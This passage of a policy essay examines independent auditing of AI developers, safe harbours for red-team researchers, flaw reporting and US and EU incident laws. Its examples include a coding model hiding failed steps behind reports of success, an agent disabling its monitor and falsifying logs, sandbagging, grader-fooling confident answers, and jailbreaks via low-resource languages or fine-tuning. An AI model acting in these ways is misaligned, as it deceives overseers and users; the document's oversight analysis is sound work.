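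When auditors ask for something outside the original terms, the company should agree unless it can give them a specific reason to refuse. This reverses the burden of proof in the Forum's minimum-information rule, which requires the assessor to show a need. Brundage and colleagues would send disagreements to independent mediation and have auditors treat a refusal of access without good reason as a bad sign in itself.

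Ideally, auditors would stay at AI companies permanently, just as the American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant. Where that isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews whose length depends on what the auditors find. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six.

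The safeguards are meant to make this much access acceptable to the developer. Auditors use company laptops that log their activity, take no copies away and sign non-disclosure agreements. The company can vet them, escort them in sensitive areas and keep them away from unrelated work. Auditors may also have to wait before joining a competitor. In return, the company promises not to sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope, and the contract preserves their whistleblower rights.

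Auditors would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the auditors would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to a named senior employee and then, if necessary, to the board. Charnock and colleagues would later add a route to government.

The paper is less firm about publication than these recommendations suggest. It mentions exit clauses as one way to reassure developers, which would let a company withdraw before the findings were published. Such a clause would defeat the purpose when publication mattered most, and the paper acknowledges that companies could use one to suppress adverse findings.

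### What Amodei and Altman promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, he promised a review team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment teams. Under his proposal, the company could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable.

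Altman followed on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, as quoted by NPR. The phrase means little until someone specifies the type of employee, because a company's employees include both senior alignment researchers and sales staff.

Under an arrangement announced in October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. The company gave up any right to block METR's publications and may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR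 may describe what kind of material the company removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers. In the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

METR wants to use such access to find out whether a model misbehaved and why. In October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that METR proposes to investigate incidents by reading the transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. A tester with only an API account could do none of this for an incident inside the company.

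*Embedded Assessments* calls for access like a senior alignment researcher's, and OpenAI's November pilots gave less. Apollo's team of six has four months and can see training data, internal test results and versions of models from during training. But if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Even so, a senior alignment researcher doesn't normally need clearance to talk to a colleague.

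### One claim, examined at each level

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising audits around the developer's own safety claims, which auditors would try to verify or falsify. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies this approach to the claim that a model does not subvert its developers' control. The paper splits that claim into four parts that auditors can check separately: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, it never happened in internal use, and monitors would detect reasoning that led to it.

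The same division applies to a more everyday claim. Suppose a developer states that its coding model does not conceal its errors from users. Here, a model conceals an error if a step fails, the failure appears in the model's working record, and the model still reports success.

At AL1, an auditor can give the model 1,000 programming jobs in which one step cannot succeed, for example because a file is missing, and compare each report with what happened. A single false report of success would refute the claim if the reasoning text mentioned the failure. If the auditor finds none, the true rate on jobs like these is probably below 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 jobs would produce no cases only about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the model behaves the same way in real use. Earlier versions of the model provide a partial check. If concealment became common halfway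 through training and then disappeared, the auditor would need to find out whether later training had removed it or only made it harder to see.

AL2 adds token probabilities, so the auditor can measure how likely the model was to write "passed" instead of "failed", or the reverse, even if the false word never appeared in its output. The auditor can also fine-tune the model on a few examples of concealment. If the habit appears almost immediately, it may already have been latent, although teaching a model to conceal doesn't prove that it did so before. The company's detailed test methods might reveal a simpler problem, such as testers counting false statements but ignoring reports that omitted the failure.

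With AL3 access, the auditor can train a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) on true and false statements, then run it on the model's reports of success. A strong signal would suggest that the model internally represents a report as false, even when its reasoning text shows no sign of deception. This wouldn't be proof, because a probe can pick up some other difference between the two sets of statements. The full internal transcripts would show whether the company's testers had already seen concealment.

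None of the three levels includes records of real use. An embedded auditor could sample those records and ask engineers how training rewarded reports of success. This matters because Anthropic has described a training exploit in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. A model trained that way could learn to sound sure when it is wrong.

An AAL-2 auditor would have to assume that the sampled records were typical. At AAL-3, auditors could choose their own records and repeat the work after every update, but only at AAL-4 could they confidently rule out that the company had doctored the records. Even then, they could prove only that concealed errors are rare, such as in fewer than one real job in 1,000, and not that the model never conceals one. A developer that wants outsiders to verify its claim should state it as a rate of this kind.

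### Cost, scarce auditors and false assurance

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. The lower figures may be optimistic for investigations that involve reading a lot of material. METR and Redwood's AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of API credits, not counting salaries.

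Charnock and colleagues reply that standard contracts and a single contact person would save work, that much of the setup resembles hiring an employee, and that finding serious faults early would be worth far more than it cost. They don't estimate that benefit, but the comparison is plausible. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The largest developers probably mind the staff time and delay more than the auditors' fees.

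The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and points out that the large banks Anthropic compares itself to have teams of examiners and decades of established process. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, which suggests that a quarterly schedule would be tight.

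Both groups of researchers accept that qualified auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and having lead auditors bring in specialist subcontractors, while Charnock and colleagues expect demand to attract more people. Neither will help much in the next year or two. Some of the proposed safeguards would make the shortage worse. Rotating auditors to keep them independent, for example, requires more auditors and loses what they have learned about the company. For now, auditing more companies would mean auditing each one less thoroughly.

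Krell also warns of false assurance. In his experience, small teams make real findings in the areas they reach, and "the rest is sampling error dressed up as assurance". Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels address this by specifying what an audit at each level could not have detected. Charnock and colleagues likewise want auditors to publish the limits of their access, and they warn that merely announcing that a review took place could mislead people. These measures work well for an insurer or a regulator who reads the report, but they do less for a customer who sees only that a company has passed an outside audit.

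Advocates of deep access fear that companies will hide bad results, but AAL-1 and AAL-2, the only levels Brundage and colleagues expected to be practical in 2026, both assume that the company is not actively deceiving its auditors. Audits at those levels can catch carelessness and selective reporting. A company determined to hide something could probably still do it, although each extra interview and log sample would increase the number of people and records it had to control.

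## The case for open research with legal protection

Embedded auditors can see a great deal, but METR's team of six at Anthropic could never cover every way people use chatbots, in every language. Some researchers therefore want anyone acting in good faith to be able to test a public system without asking its developer first.

The best evidence for open research is what uninvited testers have already found. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many examples. One group got past GPT-4's refusals by asking in languages for which there is little training data, and others used developers' own fine-tuning services to remove a model's safeguards. None of them needed access to staff or internal records. Having many testers helps most with faults that appear only under certain conditions, because somebody has to think of the trigger, and a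 pharmacist or a Kiswahili speaker will try things that a security specialist won't. Open testing can't replace inside access, though, because it doesn't reach unreleased models or internal test results.

### What deters testers

To find out whether a chatbot will help someone forge a prescription, a tester has to ask it to, and asking may break the company's rules. In early 2024 the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited many tests of this kind. The companies wrote these terms to stop criminals, but the terms also applied to researchers and often allowed the company to close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

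Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They describe one case, in which an artist tested whether Midjourney's image generator was plagiarising existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. An academic who loses an account may also have to stop unrelated work that uses the same model.

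Testers also face legal risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around technical locks on copyrighted material. It isn't clear how far either law covers a cleverly worded prompt, but researchers have reason to worry. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

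The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover research on problems like a chatbot's bad medical advice, which isn't obviously a security flaw. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) point out that Congress had also encouraged companies to protect security research, but not AI safety research.

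According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers responded by choosing tamer tests, waiting for others to go first, or sharing serious findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did test AI systems, so it leaves out anyone who gave up entirely and may understate the problem.

### Protection from lawsuits and protection from bans

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two separate promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It treats their testing as authorised, waives any terms of service that forbid it, and says publicly that they acted in good faith if somebody else sues them. Under a technical safe harbour, the company promises not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and to offer an appeal and restore access if it does so by mistake. With only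 legal protection, a researcher could publish without fear of a lawsuit from the company but still lose their account.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users or reading their private data, and report flaws promptly. They would keep a flaw's details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal law, and in some countries generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. Only governments could exempt researchers from those laws.

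Longpre said in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that about 350 researchers had signed an open letter supporting such protections. The 2024 paper also reviewed the policies of Cohere and the six companies named above. None of the seven offered a full legal safe harbour for research on how models behave. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers reported the harmful results, but it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI came closest. It added "academic model safety research" to its protections after reading a draft of the paper. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a process for appealing against a ban.

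### Misusers who pose as researchers

The legal safe harbour would give little protection to criminals who claim to be researchers, because it depends on what people do, not who they say they are. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the paper's authors explain that testers would have to be able to justify their actions afterwards in court. Anyone who had broken the law or ignored the disclosure rules would get no protection. A lawsuit over terms of service is also unlikely to worry someone planning a serious crime.

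The technical safe harbour is riskier, since an account that the company hesitates to suspend would be useful to a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register before they start, giving their names, institution, API key, timetable and any forbidden topics they plan to test. When monitoring flags an account, staff look for a registration and can suspend the account if there isn't one. If there is, they check whether they recognise the institution, the requests match the plan and the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. An account registered for a study of medical advice would fail if it were used to request malware. The company could still suspend an account that passed, but the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

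Another option is for universities and non-profits to approve researchers themselves and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data.

These checks would probably catch most impostors, but they would come too late if the reply itself was dangerous, such as a workable design for a biological weapon. For tests like that, it makes more sense to vet people in advance and have them work in a controlled setting, as OpenAI did with its invited biologists. But vetting brings back some of the gatekeeping the proposal was meant to remove. An independent artist, like the one Midjourney suspended, might not belong to any institution on the approved list. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these trade-offs need more empirical study.

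### Company policies since the 2024 review

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) again reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it drew on the 2024 review, so it doesn't show whether companies had changed since then. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) provides newer and broader evidence on disclosure policies at 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36% had no policy and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. The policies most consistently accepted reports about access to data, faulty permissions and ways to copy a model. They most often excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

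Piao and colleagues classed 46 companies as actively clarifying their position on AI flaws, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. A sample this large must include many small firms, so the counts don't specifically describe the leading developers. But they suggest that disclosure policies often don't cover flaws such as a chatbot giving false medical advice.

HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research in January. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the safe harbour was meant to build on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier standard for security research. Shared wording saves researchers from interpreting a different promise at each company, but it binds only the companies that adopt it.

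Some companies also run researcher access programmes, which give approved applicants free or cheaper use of their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published terms as of December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both granted access one project at a time and required a new application for further access. Their ordinary usage policies still applied, and neither company disclosed its rules on what participants could publish. These programmes help with costs but provide neither a safe harbour nor standing access. Longpre and colleagues (2024) also reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to be accepted.

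### Reporting one flaw to several companies

Permission to test is of limited use if the findings don't reach people who can act on them. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and then created one meant to connect them. The project builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper led by Longpre that called for better ways for outsiders to disclose flaws. Both papers use "flaw" broadly, to include bias and dangerous advice as well as security holes.

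Suppose a pharmacist discovers that adding a line of odd symbols to a request makes chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explain how to forge prescriptions. She would have to report the flaw separately to each company, after working out whether each one accepted reports of this type. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, Google's had 10 to 12 and Anthropic's had 9 to 20. If she told only one company, the other two might never hear about the flaw, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

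With FLARE-AI, she would go through the following steps:

1. She answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Her answers are no, yes and no, so the software classes the flaw as a vulnerability. If she had answered yes to the last question, the software would have blocked the report and told her where to take it, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.
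2. She describes the flaw and how to reproduce it. Only six fields are compulsory, but she can also record each model's version and whether she used the app or the API. Developers said they needed these details, and most existing forms don't ask for them separately.
3. The software shows her the companies' relevant policies and suggests where to send the report.
4. She downloads a report in a standard format that other software can read. If she wants, FLARE-AI also sends it to all three developers and to a coordinator such as CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies handle software flaws. It doesn't keep a central copy.

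*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a related method in which organisations subscribe to reports by tag. Meta could receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", for example, while a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity. Tags could also alert a company that had built a product on the faulty model, even if the pharmacist had never heard of that company.

Each developer would still decide whether to fix the flaw. The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try prototypes on real flaws, but it has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Repairs may also be hard to confirm. A model might refuse the forged prescription nine times and provide it on the tenth, or an unannounced update might hide the problem before anyone reproduces it. Sending a working attack to more organisations also makes a leak more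 likely.

The pharmacist also faces a legal risk, because reporting under her own name may amount to admitting that she broke three companies' terms of service. Only 3 of the 12 existing systems allowed anonymous reports. FLARE-AI also allows them, but she would need a safe harbour to publish under her own name without that risk.

### Who has the means to test

Legal protection helps only people who have the skills, computing power and model access to run a test. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. For each one, they asked who designed the evaluation and who controlled the resources it depended on. Four of the African cases show the range:

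| Project | Who designed it | Who controlled the resources | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test in ten languages | Mainly Singapore's institute | Singapore's institute | None documented |
| Joint test of AI agents | Singapore and the UK, with some tasks from Kenya | The lead institutes | Minimal |
| AfroBench, covering 64 African languages | African researchers | Companies providing temporary credits | Partial |
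| Speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda | Sunbird AI | Sunbird AI, using a grant | High, but limited by cost |

In the test of agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Automated scores disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model used for scoring. The disagreement was generally worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring. Lack of money can't fully explain this division of work, since there is no record of Canada running the models either. The published documents don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run them.

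Adan and colleagues conclude that evaluators who designed an evaluation without controlling its resources never gained more than partial independence. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat the tests, so the individual cases are more informative. Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, tested OpenAI's models using free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked at the company. IrokoBench relied on support from five short-term sources.

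Expensive hardware isn't always the obstacle. Sunbird's study needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound used a single ordinary graphics card, yet the African hospitals that supplied scans had no documented part in the design or analysis. A safe harbour wouldn't have changed that. Adan and colleagues want participants to have access for several years and a real say in what to test and how to score it.

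### Open weights as an alternative

Releasing a model's weights removes several of these obstacles, so some would see it as a better remedy than company promises. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that much independent testing used Meta's Llama models because researchers could run them locally, without risking the suspension of an account. Researchers could also study the model's internal workings and repeat an experiment months later on the same version. This argument is stronger now that open-weight models handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter and Vercel.

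Researchers who use open weights still need suitable hardware, and the licence may impose conditions. Llama 2's licence, for example, ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

A more serious limit is that inspecting an open model does not verify a closed one. An attack that works on Llama may also work on ChatGPT, so it is worth trying, but researchers still have to test it on ChatGPT through an account and under OpenAI's terms. If Llama resists the attack, that is very weak evidence that ChatGPT would too.

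Flaws are also harder to repair in an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the weights. If the pharmacist reports the flaw she found, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants the faulty one can keep using it. A 90-day delay before publication may give hosting companies time to switch to the corrected version, but it won't fix the copies already on other people's machines.

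Releasing weights to allow outside scrutiny therefore makes most sense when the developer could accept the worst likely misuse of the model. For more dangerous models, researchers still need access to systems that companies control, and companies can refuse it unless the law requires them to grant it.

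## The case for duties set by law, and what the laws now require

Apart from ordinary accounts and downloaded weights, almost all the access described so far depends on the developer's consent. A developer can turn down an evaluator's terms, let a contract run out or rewrite the policy that protects researchers. People who want legislation argue that outside scrutiny matters most when a company would rather avoid it, and that voluntary arrangements are least reliable in those cases.

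Companies can narrow their promises before anyone signs a contract. Altman promised "employee-like access", but the terms of OpenAI's November pilots were narrower. OpenAI may well widen those terms, but its evaluators can't force it to.

Voluntary schemes also cover only the companies that choose to join. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' policies in 2025 and found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though any of them may have had one. OpenAI told the Institute that it had plans for AI safety incidents and had rolled back an update to GPT-4o after finding it too flattering. But a plan for fixing faults internally doesn't oblige a company to report them to anyone outside.

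Competition is another argument for a legal duty. A company that opens its records to auditors spends staff time and risks embarrassing findings, while a rival that refuses avoids both. A legal duty puts the same burden on each company.

Legislators have accepted parts of this case. Most of what they have passed hasn't started yet:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
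| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force for general-purpose models; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State's first anonymised summary of incidents, from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and yearly audits from January 2028 |
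| California SB 813 | Signed | Takes effect in January 2027; criteria for verification organisations due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Signed | Register of auditors, and a ban on unregistered audits, from January 2029 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Imposes no duties unless Congress passes it |

### The European Union

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

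Under the Code, signatories have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and couldn't find one. Both exceptions could cover many models, because the first relies on a judgement about safety that the outside test might have overturned, and the shortage of evaluators makes the second easy to meet.

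After release, signatories give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, including its reasoning text, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This is far more access than a researcher gets through an ordinary account. Each signatory publishes its criteria for selecting evaluators and chooses among the applicants.

Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. This combines the legal and technical safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse people's data or endanger the public, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The promise covers evaluators the developer has accepted, so it probably wouldn't protect a pharmacist who found a flaw through her own account.

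The Commission's powers apply whether or not a developer has signed the code of practice. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. It can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer, including for refusing access to the model, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

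None of the American laws below gives a regulator a comparable power to test a model. But this power matters only if the Commission uses it, which requires scarce specialists whom other organizations are also trying to hire.

### What California counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

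Every frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition has four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
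4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".

The fourth part excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and it covers other deception only if the episode shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially grown.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

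These definitions exclude most failures that an outside tester of a chatbot would look for. If the man who asked about ibuprofen gets no warning and ends up in hospital, the chatbot's developer doesn't have to report it. A thousand such cases wouldn't have to be reported either, because each is a separate incident and bad medical advice isn't among the three kinds of conduct. The definitions also exclude the GPT-4o update that flattered its users and a companion chatbot that gradually confirmed a lonely man's delusions.

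Serious security failures can also fall outside the definition. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the first part doesn't apply. The matching clause in the Act's chapter on whistleblowers is broader and also covers weight theft that causes "damage to, or loss of, property", but that chapter doesn't determine what developers must report.

Only the fourth part can cover a near miss, because it does not require an injury. Suppose a company's coding agent disables the software that monitors it and writes false log entries, and an engineer notices before anything worse happens. The company would have to report this if the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and its own staff would judge that first. Sandbagging is harder to classify. A model that fakes ignorance in a chemistry test is arguably deceiving its developer outside any test "designed to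 elicit" deception, but a lawyer could reply that a chemistry test is neither a control nor a form of monitoring.

Legislators said they wanted to warn officials of serious dangers from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, which helps explain the high threshold for reporting. A duty to report every wrong answer would also overwhelm a small state office. But much of what outsiders would like to learn from is more serious than a wrong answer and still falls short of 50 casualties.

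The AI Act's term, "serious incident", is much broader and includes the death of one person or serious harm to someone's health, if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. The hospital case could therefore be reportable in Europe, though the developer would have to learn of it and connect it to its model. The Future of Life Institute says that, under the Code, signatories look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them.

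### When the clock starts

Three American states now use the phrase "critical safety incident", but their reporting deadlines differ. California allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described that period as running from "determining" that an incident occurred, but legislators amended the law in March 2026.

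These words could matter more than the number of days. Suppose an engineer finds gaps in an agent's log on Monday the 1st. On Wednesday the 3rd, she reads the agent's reasoning text and sees that it planned to hide its actions. On Friday the 12th, a committee of managers concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

In Illinois the reporting period probably starts on the 3rd, so the report is due on the 6th, before the committee has met. If New York's period runs from a determination, the report is due on the 15th, or later if the committee takes longer. In California the deadline is the 18th or the 27th, depending on whether the company "discovered" the incident when the engineer understood the evidence or when the managers classified it. Illinois's wording is the best of the three for outsiders, because a company can't postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion.

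| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | All frontier developers | Frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| To whom | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
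| Which events | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California |
| When the clock starts | When the developer learns that its model was involved | On "discovering" the incident | On "determining" that it occurred, as Axios described the 2025 text | On learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
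| What becomes public | No publication step in the Future of Life Institute's summary | Yearly anonymised totals; individual reports are exempt from public-records law | Not part of Latham & Watkins' comparison of the three states | Yearly anonymised totals, the first by January 2029; individual reports are exempt |

The reports California requires can be very short. They must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. They don't have to include logs or a cause. The Code calls for the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm, a root-cause analysis and the corrective action. Signatories then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

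Members of the public can also file reports in California through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. An outside evaluator can therefore alert the state to a dangerous model but has no right to a response and won't be able to look up whether the developer reported the same event.

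### Promises that become enforceable

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but it gives no outsider a right to test their systems. Each developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that barely involved them could apparently comply by saying so.

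SB 53 makes a large developer's voluntary promise legally enforceable once the developer writes it into its framework. If the framework says an outside laboratory will test each new model for help with bioweapons, skipping the test breaks the law, and so does making a materially false statement about having done it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can still withdraw the promise by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

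The penalties are also light. For the smallest company in the "large" category, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause refers only to large ones.

The whistleblower rules may prove more useful than the reports when a company conceals a failure. If employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents disclose a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish them for it. If such an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. An employee who tells METR about a concealed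 test result would therefore need some other protection, such as a term in METR's contract.

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists third-party review of the developer's safety plan among the bill's original requirements. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original maximum penalties as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final law dropped the outside review and cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. According to IRMI, which publishes reference material on insurance and risk, only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and people who suffer harm can't sue under it.

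### The audit that Illinois requires

In July 2026, Illinois went further by requiring every large frontier developer there to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance each year, starting in January 2028. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls this the first such requirement in the United States.

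The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company still picks the auditor. It can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can forbid copying or even note-taking. These precautions resemble those that Charnock and colleagues proposed for embedded assessments, but under their proposal, auditors would also run live systems and interview staff. The Illinois text mentions "materials" but never expressly mentions the model, so an auditor and a company could disagree about whether testing the model is reasonably necessary.

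The purpose of the audit probably favours the company in that dispute. The auditor has to say whether the developer "substantially complied" with one section of the Act, the one on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to giving each new model a quiz on pathogens and delaying release if the score exceeds 80%. The auditor can check that staff gave the quiz, recorded the score correctly and followed the rule. If they did, the developer has complied, even if the quiz is a poor guide to the danger.

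This is confirmation in the Frontier Model Forum's sense, and it has the same weakness as the audits in the White House accord. But an auditor with unredacted documents could still find that a company skipped a test, dropped a bad score or gave its safety officer no authority to stop a release, since the report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls. The Act covers incident reporting in a separate section, so the auditor will examine it mainly through what the framework says about identifying and responding to incidents.

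Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows the developer to redact that version too. The developer can remove trade secrets and material bearing on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why. The developer first decides what falls into those categories, and the Act doesn't give the auditor the right METR has at Anthropic to say publicly whether a redaction was justified.

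### Independent verification organisations

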